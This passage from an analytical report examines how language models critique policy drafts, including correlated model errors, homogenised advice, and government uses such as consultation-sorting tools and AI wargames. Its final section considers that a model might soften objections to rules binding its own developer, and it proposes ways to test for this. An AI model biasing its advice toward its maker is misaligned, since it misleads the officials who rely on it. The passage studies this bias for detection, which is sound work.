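3. After each deadline, judges who don't know who made the prediction decide whether it came true.
4. The organisers compare the scores with a simple rule, such as how often similar policies have failed in that way before.

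The limit of three stops a critic from succeeding by listing everything. For the draft agreement on superintelligence, "the treaty will fail" would be too vague, but judges could check within months whether "at least one party will miss the 120-day deadline for moving its large chip clusters into declared facilities."

A critic could still score well through luck or copying. Paleka and colleagues warn that many outcomes can depend on a single event. If 30 predictions about American AI policy all depend on one election, a critic that assumes the same winner in every prediction has a good chance of scoring very well. The test should therefore cover several countries and periods. A model with a search tool could also copy objections that experts have already published. The organisers could give every critic the published commentary and score only what each one adds.

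Average Brier scores also give little weight to predicting rare disasters. Suppose a certain kind of failure happens to 5% of policies. A critic that always answers 5% has an average Brier score of 0.0475, so even perfect foresight would improve the score by less than 0.05. Improving from 0.25 to 0.15 on even-odds questions would count for twice as much. The organisers should report rare failures separately, since the drafters of a superintelligence treaty fear those most.

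The main drawback is the long wait for results. By the time a law has failed, the models that critiqued it will probably be obsolete, so the results will mostly show whether the method of using them was sound.

### What a failed policy can prove

Even in a test with no leakage, a policy's failure doesn't show which objection was right. Suppose a country starts licensing AI developers. One critic warns that the regulator has too few engineers, another that small companies will leave, and a third that the legal definition of an AI model will go out of date. Five years later, all three problems have occurred to some extent and parliament repeals the law. An inquiry may blame the shortage of engineers, but that is a judgement other experts may dispute. A test that treats the inquiry's conclusion as the correct answer partly measures agreement with the inquiry.

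When drafters follow good advice, they also remove the evidence that it was good. If they close the gap that would let companies train in instalments, nobody will exploit it, and the objection will look like a false alarm. Suppose a critic makes ten correct objections. If the drafters act on eight and the other two cause trouble, events confirm only two of the ten. If they had ignored the critic, events might have confirmed all ten. A good critic's record will therefore look worse the more the drafters trust it. If the drafters act on a wrong objection, events won't show that it was wrong either, so the record may not reveal that a critic's advice only makes laws longer.

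Critics could instead make conditional predictions, such as "if this clause stays as it is, companies will train in instalments within two years", which can be tested only if the clause is kept. But drafters tend to keep the clauses where they found the objections weak, so the testable predictions are not a fair sample. An organisation that writes many minor internal rules could withhold a random half of the objections from its drafters and see how often the predicted trouble occurs. Nobody should do that with a treaty on superintelligence, where it makes more sense to have experts judge the mechanism behind each objection.

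## Whether shared models make strategists think alike

A language model can improve every plan it reviews and still leave the people who write plans worse off as a group. Suppose ten institutes review a draft treaty that has ten serious flaws, and each institute, working alone, finds four at random. The probability that all ten institutes miss a particular flaw is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so together they find every flaw about 94% of the time. If each institute instead asks a model that points out the same six flaws to all of them, every institute does better, but nobody finds the other four. If the institutes used the model to review ten plans of their own, all ten plans would remain open to the same attacks.

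Researchers call this loss of variety homogenisation. It happens in the example only because the model replaces the institutes' own reviews. An institute that did its own review first and then added the model's six flaws would lose nothing. How much variety is lost depends on how similar the models' objections are and on whether people stop looking for flaws once they have a list that seems complete.

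### Why different models give similar answers

Developers train most models on much the same public text. In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride argues that this pulls models towards whatever people have said most often. A model gives common ideas a high probability, and the software that picks each token rarely chooses an unlikely one, so a rare idea may be in the training data but almost never appear in an answer. McBride uses "mean" loosely, for the centre of gravity of what people have written on a subject. A model that expresses this well is excellent at summarising a literature but much worse at finding a strategy that nobody has proposed. When asked about a treaty, it readily raises verification and withdrawal, because people have written about them for decades.

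McBride also concludes that language models cannot make scientific or strategic breakthroughs. This is already out of date for mathematics, where models have solved long-standing open problems. But mathematicians can check a proof, so a system can try many unlikely ideas and discard the failures. In a debate among strategy scholars (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Do Strategy?*), Felipe Csaszar notes that chess programs combine a rough judgement of each position with a search through billions of moves, and he expects similar systems to find strategies that people overlook. He concedes that strategy has no win or loss for a model to learn from, as a game does, and wants researchers to build benchmarks that supply an equivalent. Treaties are an especially hard case, so McBride's argument is still persuasive there.

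Tuning models towards answers that people approve of probably narrows the range of what they say even further. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that the automated scorers used in training and evaluation matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of two good answers was better. A developer who relies on such a scorer may train away answers that only some people like. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that models may resemble each other because they learn from shared data or from text that other models wrote, but they can't confirm either cause because companies keep the details of their training private.

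### The same advice for every firm

A study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, summarised in Harvard Business Review in 2026 by its authors, ran more than 15,000 trials of strategic advice with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each trial described a company and asked the model to choose between two strategies, such as automating jobs or using technology to help the people who do them. The models mostly clustered around the same fashionable options, which the researchers call "trendslop", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. Their choices should have varied if they were responding to each company's circumstances. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference.

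The Profit Elevator, a business newsletter, reports that the models preferred distinctive products to low prices, long-term to short-term earnings, and collaboration to competition, although DeepSeek's model chose to compete. They were divided on only one of the seven choices, whether to exploit an existing market or open a new one. The newsletter also reports that details about the company hardly changed the advice, and that reversing the order of the options changed it somewhat but didn't alter the overall pattern.

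Some of this advice may be right for most firms, and neither account reports what human consultants, who also follow fashions, would have said about the same companies. But a treaty's drafters should be wary of a critic that favors collaboration regardless of the circumstances, because it may recommend a joint institution to two governments that have strong reasons to cheat. The researchers still think models are useful for suggesting alternatives and finding blind spots. Since the direction of the bias is known, a drafter could, for example, ask for the best argument against collaboration.

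### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known evidence that different models produce similar answers. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. To measure similarity, they used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers from the same model were even more similar, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Two models sometimes used the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

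Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter one in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style. This doesn't explain all of it, because pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

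Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river was mentioned in 80% of the answers from their own sample of 15 models and 90% of those in the original researchers' data. That is very little variety, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a reliable sample of human answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

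### When models make the same mistakes

Mistakes that models share might harm a treaty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. People would also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, each may therefore become a better critic, but consulting a second one may help less.

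Kim and colleagues then simulated up to 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Many of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. The equivalent in treaty review would be a flaw that every institute's model ranks too low to mention.

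A standard formula converts this kind of overlap into an effective number of independent critics. If *n* critics have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent critics. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation. Suppose each critic's verdict has variance *v*. The average of *n* independent verdicts has variance *v*/*n*. If the verdicts are correlated, each one also moves partly with the other *n* − 1, which raises the variance to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent verdicts whose average would be equally uncertain.

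Ten critics with a correlation of *r* = 0.6 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent critics. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracies should have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied the formula to five models that classified software.

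| | Number | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Models judging sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Models classifying software | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| People judging sentences, three datasets | 10 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 4.0 to 5.8 |

The correlations for people are derived from Kohli's effective numbers. The comparison favours people because their majority view served as the correct answer, so any mistake most of them shared counted as correct. Even so, ten people were equivalent to well under ten independent judges.

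### Voting and pooling

The formula applies to critics who vote. Critics who pool their objections can do better, because a flaw goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. Litvak's test with planted errors showed this gain.

Correlated errors reduce the gain from adding a second critic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, and the formula applies equally to missed flaws. If two critics each miss a flaw 40% of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it 16% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss it about 30% of the time (0.16 + 0.6 × 0.24). A single critic that missed 25% of flaws would then catch more than the pair.

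Choosing models from different companies seems to help less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading their verdicts from their internal activity rather than their written answers. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the verdicts that rate rose slightly. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel also combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the most correlated. Asking several companies' models for objections is still sensible, since it takes little effort and Litvak's result comes from a task closer to this one. But if three models approve a clause, a drafter should treat that as little more than one approval.

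### Better individual work, less varied groups

Similar suggestions narrow a field only if people adopt them, as they often did in a group of experiments summarised in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026). Doshi and Hauser found that readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative, but the stories were more alike. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports an experiment in which only 6% of the toy ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. The same review describes 52,000 chess players who improved with AI feedback but converged on similar openings. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated product ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top 10%, but were less varied.

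*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled the experiments that measured variety and estimated that AI help reduces it by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. The size of the effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33) because the estimate rests on six comparisons with about 1,000 participants.

What people ask a shared model to do affects how alike their work becomes. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), people wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI only polishing the explanation of a metaphor they had already thought of. Metaphors based on AI's ideas were noticeably more alike, while those from people who used AI only for polishing were about as varied as those written without it. However, outside raters gave individuals higher marks when AI supplied the ideas, so a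 writer who wants a good rating has a reason to use AI in the way that makes the group's work less varied.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found the same division in ordinary work. It compared 61,565 programs submitted to 285 public machine-learning contests between 2019 and 2026. After ChatGPT's release, the code became more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no comparable change in how contestants approached the problems. The clearest convergence was in an arbitrary starting number that most programmers don't care about. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set one used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Burtch's explanation is that people converge on whatever they leave to the model and stay varied in what they decide themselves. Contestants also had a strong incentive to differ because they were competing on a public leaderboard. An official who asks a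 model "what is wrong with this treaty?" leaves the model to decide entirely where to look.

Convergence can also be an improvement. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought people with opposite leanings closer together and made them 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. If every institute corrects its mistakes about chip counts, their plans will become more alike and better. Convergence is harmful when they all stop considering a worthwhile idea.

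### Reviewers who find the same problems

Peer review is the closest of these settings to criticising a policy, because its value depends on reviewers noticing different things. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how much reviewers of the same paper overlapped in the problems they raised at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review raised 5.46 problems that the first two had not, down from 6.12 for 2026.

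Gusev also ran a detector of AI-written text on the reviews. In those two years, flagged pairs overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs. Even if every pair had gone from unflagged to flagged, that difference would not explain the whole increase of 9.3 points. Reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and written them up themselves, which the detector could miss, or something else may have changed between the two conferences. The drop in new problems is modest, at 11%, so a third reviewer is still well worth having.

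Two other studies of peer review suggest that AI reviewers can resemble one another and still add something to a human panel. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a narrower range of perspectives among AI reviewers than among human reviewers of ICLR papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) enlisted 45 scientists to help examine reviews of papers in Nature journals. It found that 26% of the AI reviewers' points were ones the human reviewers had not made, while three AI reviewers together covered less than half of the human reviewers' points.

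### Were the experts varied to begin with?

Defenders of model critics can reply that the people who write AI treaties already think alike. They form a small community that reads the same papers, and most players of Intelligence Rising came from circles already interested in AI risk. If ten such experts had a correlation of 0.3, they would count as only 2.7 independent critics, and an outsider with different blind spots would help them a lot. The correlation is invented, but the reply is a good one, within limits.

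A model is trained on the field's published work on AI treaties, so it will probably repeat many of the field's assumptions about them. It is more useful for bringing in literature that people in the field haven't read, such as the history of fisheries inspection or bank supervision. This benefit doesn't grow with the number of users. The first institute to consult a model may raise many objections that are new to the field, but the tenth may raise almost none.

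Some strategy scholars argue that a tool everyone has can't give any company a lasting advantage. Csaszar disagrees, comparing AI to the internet in 1995, which was becoming available to everyone, though Amazon and Google used it far better than others. Institutes could likewise use the same model in different ways, by giving it different documents or having it test different assumptions. But Csaszar is explaining how a few firms can win, whereas this field needs somebody to notice each serious flaw. A few exceptional users are enough for that only if they happen to look in the right places.

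### Asking for variety

When Schaeffer and colleagues prompted models for less obvious answers, the prompts seem to have steered them away from the most common idea without clearly giving them more ideas. The study tested five alternative prompts with 15 models on 12 topics. One prompt told the model to act as a poet known for startling images, and another told it to work out what most language models would say and then do something else. The answers became much more varied by the software's measures, and the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

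Adding randomness has limits too. When Dong and Yakura raised the models' temperature, variety increased but levelled off below that of any human group. Only GPT-4o mini at the highest setting got past that level, and about one in seven of its words was then gibberish. They also gave models personas based on the real participants' backgrounds, and the best of these simulated groups reached 75% of the variety of people working without AI.

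Changing the order of work looks more promising. Dong and Yakura cite earlier studies in which people who came up with ideas before consulting a model kept more original ones than those who started with the model. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups of AI agents did better than people at first but became less varied over time, while mixed groups improved gradually and kept a better balance. For a treaty, each reviewer could write down objections before seeing the model's list. The organiser could then give the model all the reviewers' objections and ask what is missing. The model might still miss the same things as every other model, but that would not limit the objections reviewers had already written.

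### How to detect narrowing in AI governance

None of these studies looked at AI governance, but Gusev's method would be easy to apply there. Researchers could collect independent critiques of the same treaty drafts and strategies from before and after models came into wide use, split each critique into separate objections, and count how many new ones a third critic adds. A drop in that number would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove that models were the cause, because critics also converge when a draft has one obvious flaw or when they have all just read the same influential essay.

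An experiment could separate these explanations. Groups of ten reviewers would criticise a draft containing several planted flaws. Some groups would work without a model, some would start with one, and some would consult it only after writing their own lists. Experts who didn't know which group had produced an objection would decide whether it was sound. The organisers would then measure each group's average number of sound objections per reviewer and the number of different sound objections in its pooled list. If models narrow the range of objections, groups that start with one should have a higher average but a shorter pooled list. Each group yields only one pooled list, so the experiment would need several groups and several drafts.

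The planted flaws should include some that arms-control literature rarely discusses, because models will miss those if McBride's argument is right. If reviewers working alone found them and reviewers who started with a model did not, the organisers would also know which objections the model had led reviewers to overlook.

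## How governments and research institutes use these tools

The best-documented official use of language models in policy work is sorting public comments on draft laws. Thousands of people may criticise a draft, and officials have to read what they wrote. People still write the criticism, so success at this task isn't evidence that a model can criticise a draft itself or simulate a rival state.

### Sorting public comments

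The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a technical team within the government, built a tool called Consult to help process the responses. Consult first proposes a list of themes for each question. The policy team edits and approves the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. Officials can see how often each theme comes up and read the responses assigned to it.

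Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found that Consult was generally good at assigning themes in its first live test, a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. In a much larger test, on the Department for Work and Pensions' plans to reform disability benefits, 125 reviewers checked the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The table uses F1, which penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones.

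| Comparison | Responses | Identical themes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers with each other | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |

The Incubator concludes that Consult assigns themes at least as well as people do. The comparison favours Consult, though, because reviewers saw its themes first and only had to change the ones they disagreed with. If two reviewers each keep Consult's themes 73% of the time, independently, and never make the same change, they will match each other only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Consult would therefore appear to do better than the reviewers even if they had kept its themes out of haste, and the median review took 19 seconds.

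There is some evidence that reviewers were paying attention. They spent longer on long responses, and they changed many of the themes when Consult sorted responses from a campaign website. In the first phase of that test, Consult's F1 against the two reviewers was 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In the second phase, its F1 against a single reviewer rose to 0.86. In the main evaluation, policy experts gave feedback on the themes between the two phases. If they also did so in this test, a better list of themes may explain much of the rise.

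These errors matter little to an official who wants to know the public's main concerns, because the reviewers' changes moved the common themes by an average of half a place in the rankings. A treaty's drafters would care more about the unusual responses. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as making a substantive point that fitted none of the themes. At that rate, a consultation of 100,000 responses would include 4,500 of them, and one of those might be the only response to point out that a developer could train a model in instalments.

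### A test in which people did not see the answers first

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a similar system, the Consultation Analysis Tool, which has processed about 200,000 responses. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is more informative because it includes a blind test, in which analysts worked without seeing the tool's output. It also reports live pilots, in which experts started from the tool's output and corrected it.

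| | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The blind test covered 11 questions, and the pilots used different ones, 32 for finding themes and 7 for assigning them. The gap between the blind and pilot results therefore isn't an exact measure of how much the reviewers deferred to the tool, but the blind results are the better guide to what it can do alone. Google, whose Gemini models run the tool, advertises "up to 90% accuracy" on various measures, which is much closer to the pilot results than to the blind ones.

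The department estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, and could save £1.5–4 million a year if used for all such consultations. People must still review the list of themes, because the tool missed a quarter of them in the blind test. Checking the themes assigned to individual responses is optional.

To decide how many responses people should read, the department uses a model that aims for about 95% confidence that no main theme is missing. The basic arithmetic is that if a share *s* of responses mention a theme, the chance that *n* randomly chosen responses all leave it out is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a theme in 5% of responses, reading 59 brings that chance below 5%; for a theme in 1%, it takes 299. Sampling works well for common concerns, but no practical sample will reliably include an objection that only one lawyer raised. The tool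 also looks for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights", and a treaty's drafters should probably read those first.

### Military colleges and laboratories

American military institutions are experimenting with models for sorting, criticism and simulation. Their officials now often call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, but they don't mean AI that surpasses people.

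The US Naval War College used models mainly to analyse a game that people played. Its Global 21 wargame had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe how analysts fed the game's data into a system called MAGE, which helped identify key findings. The organisers kept these separate from findings that analysts had produced in other ways, then compared the two. This was a good design because neither set could influence the other beforehand. Compton and colleagues warn that such tools can have trouble separating important decisions from background noise, much as GiveWell's models failed to separate important objections from unimportant ones. Together with new simulation software, the tools also required more staff, computers and space, so they did not make this game cheaper to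 run.

By autumn 2025, a language model system at the Army's staff college could hold a full exercise scenario, military doctrine, guides to the enemy and tables of missile probabilities in a single prompt, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A separate grid helped with geography, which language models handle poorly. The journal presents such systems as a way to automate rulings and explore more possible courses of events. Rulings are easier to check when the model is given the probabilities than when it invents them, but someone still has to confirm that it applied the tables correctly.

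Johns Hopkins APL tested whether a model could replace the analyst who writes plans for a military simulation, runs them and examines the results. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) calls the answer "a resounding yes", but the laboratory was judging its own work. The Army War College uses models more modestly, to write detailed scenarios for its students' wargames, according to War Room (2026). A flawed scenario does less harm in a classroom than in a game meant to inform policy, and an instructor can correct it beforehand.

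Some military AI adversaries are not language models. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps University contest, scheduled to run from December 2026 to April 2027, in which the opponent is a program based on game theory. A language model is used only afterwards, in a tool that players can question about their strengths and weaknesses, so its role is closer to a critic's. If the program beats strong human players, that will show that it can win the simulated battle, but not that a Chinese commander would make the same moves.

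The Air Force wants to go much further. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" in a wargame. A year later, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said it planned to use AI for both the American and the enemy side. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports his suggestion that personas of commanders might help capture the confusion of war. These plans have no results to judge yet. David Deptula, a retired general, suggested that such simulations would be particularly useful for representing China, which has not recently fought a major war that the United States could observe. But without such a war, it is also hard to check whether a simulated Chinese commander is realistic.

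### Snow Globe

Snow Globe, open-source software from In-Q-Tel's laboratory, has the best-documented simulations of actors among these official tools. A person can replace any player or the adjudicator, and the CIA has used the software for games in which its staff play alongside or against simulated characters. The CIA project aims to study how people and AI can work together, so the characters don't need to predict what real leaders would do.

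*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* describes two demonstrations. In one, a single model worked through an exercise about responding to an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more. The comparison covers only speed and leaves out what people learn from playing.

The other demonstration simulated a dispute over a province between two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia. Each country's leader was either a "dove", told to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", told to pursue a national goal even if it meant starting a war. Each proposed a plan for the year without seeing the other's, and a model wrote an account of what happened.

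| Leaders | Runs that ended in armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| Azuristan dove, Crimsonia hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

Snow Globe's developers present this as evidence that personas affect the outcome, unlike in Lamparth and colleagues' earlier crisis game. The difference between two doves and two hawks is too large to be chance, though the difference between one war and four could be. But the personas specified how the leaders should weigh peace against their other goals, which almost determined the result. The demonstration shows that the software follows instructions, which a simulation needs to do. It provides no evidence that a real hawkish government would go to war 70% of the time, and the developers caution against relying on the raw frequencies.

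### Testing a model before a ministry uses it

The Futures Lab at CSIS has instead tested the models that officials might consult. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios covering military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. A later version added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

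CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to choose escalation, while Claude, GPT, Mistral and the larger Llama model tended to reduce conflict. All eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. A ministry that switched suppliers might therefore get more aggressive advice without realizing why. Western officials might also get more aggressive advice than Chinese or Russian officials would from the same model.

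These models are now old, so a ministry would have to repeat the test on any model it meant to use. The benchmark also measures only which options a model prefers. Escalation is sometimes the right choice, so the results don't show whether a model's advice is good. In 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* still cited 66,473 data points from the benchmark in arguing that the two leaders should discuss common tests for AI in crises.

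Four of the benchmark's seven authors worked for Scale AI, a company that sells AI tools for defence. In *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, CSIS recommends that governments use tests such as this one before deploying models, so Scale AI helped write a test that its own products might one day have to pass. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and evidence of bias in popular models is unlikely to help sell them. Still, governments should also want tests from people who don't sell AI products.

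### Why the institution matters

In *In War and Society, Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them*, CSIS researchers Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds (2024) argue that a model's effects depend largely on the organisation using it. They point out that people write the training text, mark the answers during training and phrase the questions. A question about nuclear escalation may produce an aggressive answer because it calls up Cold War debates about brinkmanship, while an instruction to de-escalate will produce different advice. They conclude that AI isn't inherently destabilising, and that institutions should give models narrow, clearly defined tasks, teach officials how the models fail, and experiment with them before relying on them.

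A CSIS wargame in which experts faced a nuclear-armed rival with uncertain AI capabilities has been cited as evidence that people adapt to AI. The experts' knowledge of those capabilities had no statistically significant effect on how they judged the risk of escalation. In one phase they increased surveillance to make up for missing information, but took a conciliatory diplomatic line in case the rival's AI misread them. The wargame shows how people respond to a rival that has AI, not how they respond to advice from a model.

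Later simulations mostly support Jensen and colleagues' main argument, since adding fewer than 50 words could substantially reduce a model's escalation. But the researchers go too far when they treat escalation as proof that the training data were too escalatory, because the goals that designers assign matter too. Their 2024 claim that models can't reason strategically also looks dated.

An institution that can shape a model's advice can also use the model for what Matlin calls decision laundering. And however carefully the institution writes its prompts, it can't see most of the choices the supplier made in training.

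### Safeguards in use

British officials have published evaluations of both consultation tools, along with a record describing what Consult does (DSIT's *Consult*). The Incubator has released Consult's code. Outsiders can therefore see how reviewers worked and question the results, including the comparison that favours the tool.

Human sign-off is most useful when the reviewer could realistically reach a different conclusion. A policy team editing a list of perhaps twenty themes can do that, but a reviewer accepting thousands of ready-made labels may not be able to, particularly if nobody else checks the same responses. Global 21 kept the human and model findings separate, and an institution testing a treaty could do the same with its lawyers' objections and the model's.

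Records also need to show what people changed. Consult stores the themes that the model assigned alongside the reviewers' corrections. This let the Incubator see that the model's main fault was leaving themes out, which the final version alone would not have shown. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed.

The transport tool combines several model runs and assigns a theme to a response only if most of the runs assign it, which improved the tool's accuracy. This method is better suited to counting common opinions than to finding rare objections. Google describes the tool as running on Gemini, so combining its runs is also a weaker safeguard than using models from several companies.

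Few of these safeguards show whether the model improves the final decision. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* proposes that the Pentagon require every major wargame using AI to compare staffs with and without the tools. Scale AI has products to sell, but the proposal is right. A ministry could run the same kind of trial by giving two teams the same draft regulation, letting only one use a model, and having outside experts judge the revised texts without knowing which team used it.

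### Confidential drafts and dependence on a supplier

A draft treaty is more sensitive than most consultation responses. It may reveal where a government would compromise, and an official's questions about it show which clauses worry the government. Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*. Before sending a negotiating text to such a service, a government would need to know who can read the prompts, how long the supplier keeps them and which country's courts could demand them. The government can settle access and retention by contract, but a contract can't override a foreign court.

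A government can instead run a model on its own machines. Snow Globe can do this with a model small enough for a gaming laptop. Small models produce worse output, as Thorne and colleagues' results with one showed, but a government with its own data centre could run a much larger open model. Officials could also send an outside service only a disguised clause, though a distinctive clause might still reveal the negotiation.

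Relying on one supplier also means that when the supplier replaces a model, the published accuracy figures no longer apply to the system the government uses. The open code makes it easier to move Consult to another company's model, but officials would have to repeat at least part of the evaluation after a move. Keeping a fixed set of responses that people have already sorted without AI help would make this fairly easy.

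### When the rules would bind the model's maker

If the British government consulted the public on licensing AI developers, a model made by OpenAI or Google might sort responses from its own maker and from that company's competitors and critics. The consultations on benefits and cosmetic procedures could not reveal bias for or against these groups, because they had nothing to do with AI companies. Officials could test for it by comparing Consult's accuracy on responses that support and oppose the maker's position. The Incubator tested for disability bias in a similar way and found almost no difference in accuracy between respondents with and without a disability.

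The risk is greater when a model criticises the draft itself. *Labels, Sources and Routes* found that models rate an answer slightly higher when the prompt attributes it to them. This is some evidence that models favour their own side, but it is indirect, because preferring their own answers is different from protecting their developers. A model might even be harder on its developer's interests if it had been trained to avoid any appearance of favouritism.

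A tester could measure a model's bias towards its maker by changing only the company's name in a proposed rule. In an invented example, an OpenAI model raises eight objections when the rule binds OpenAI and five when it binds Google, while other companies' models raise seven and six. The OpenAI model raises three more objections when the rule binds its maker, but the other models also raise one more, perhaps because the rule fits OpenAI's business badly. The remaining difference of two would suggest bias. A real test would need many rules and repeated runs. It should also compare how serious the objections are, since a biased model could raise the same number for both companies but make them milder when the rule binds a rival.

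This test would miss a bias that all the suppliers share. The draft agreement on superintelligence would stop every leading developer from training larger models, so models from rival companies might all rate its limits on computation as unreasonable. Their agreement would then look like independent confirmation. A tester could compare the models' objections to these limits with their objections to similar limits in another industry, such as caps on uranium enrichment. But differences between AI and uranium could justify different objections, so people with no financial stake in AI companies would still have to judge whether the objections to the AI limits were sound.
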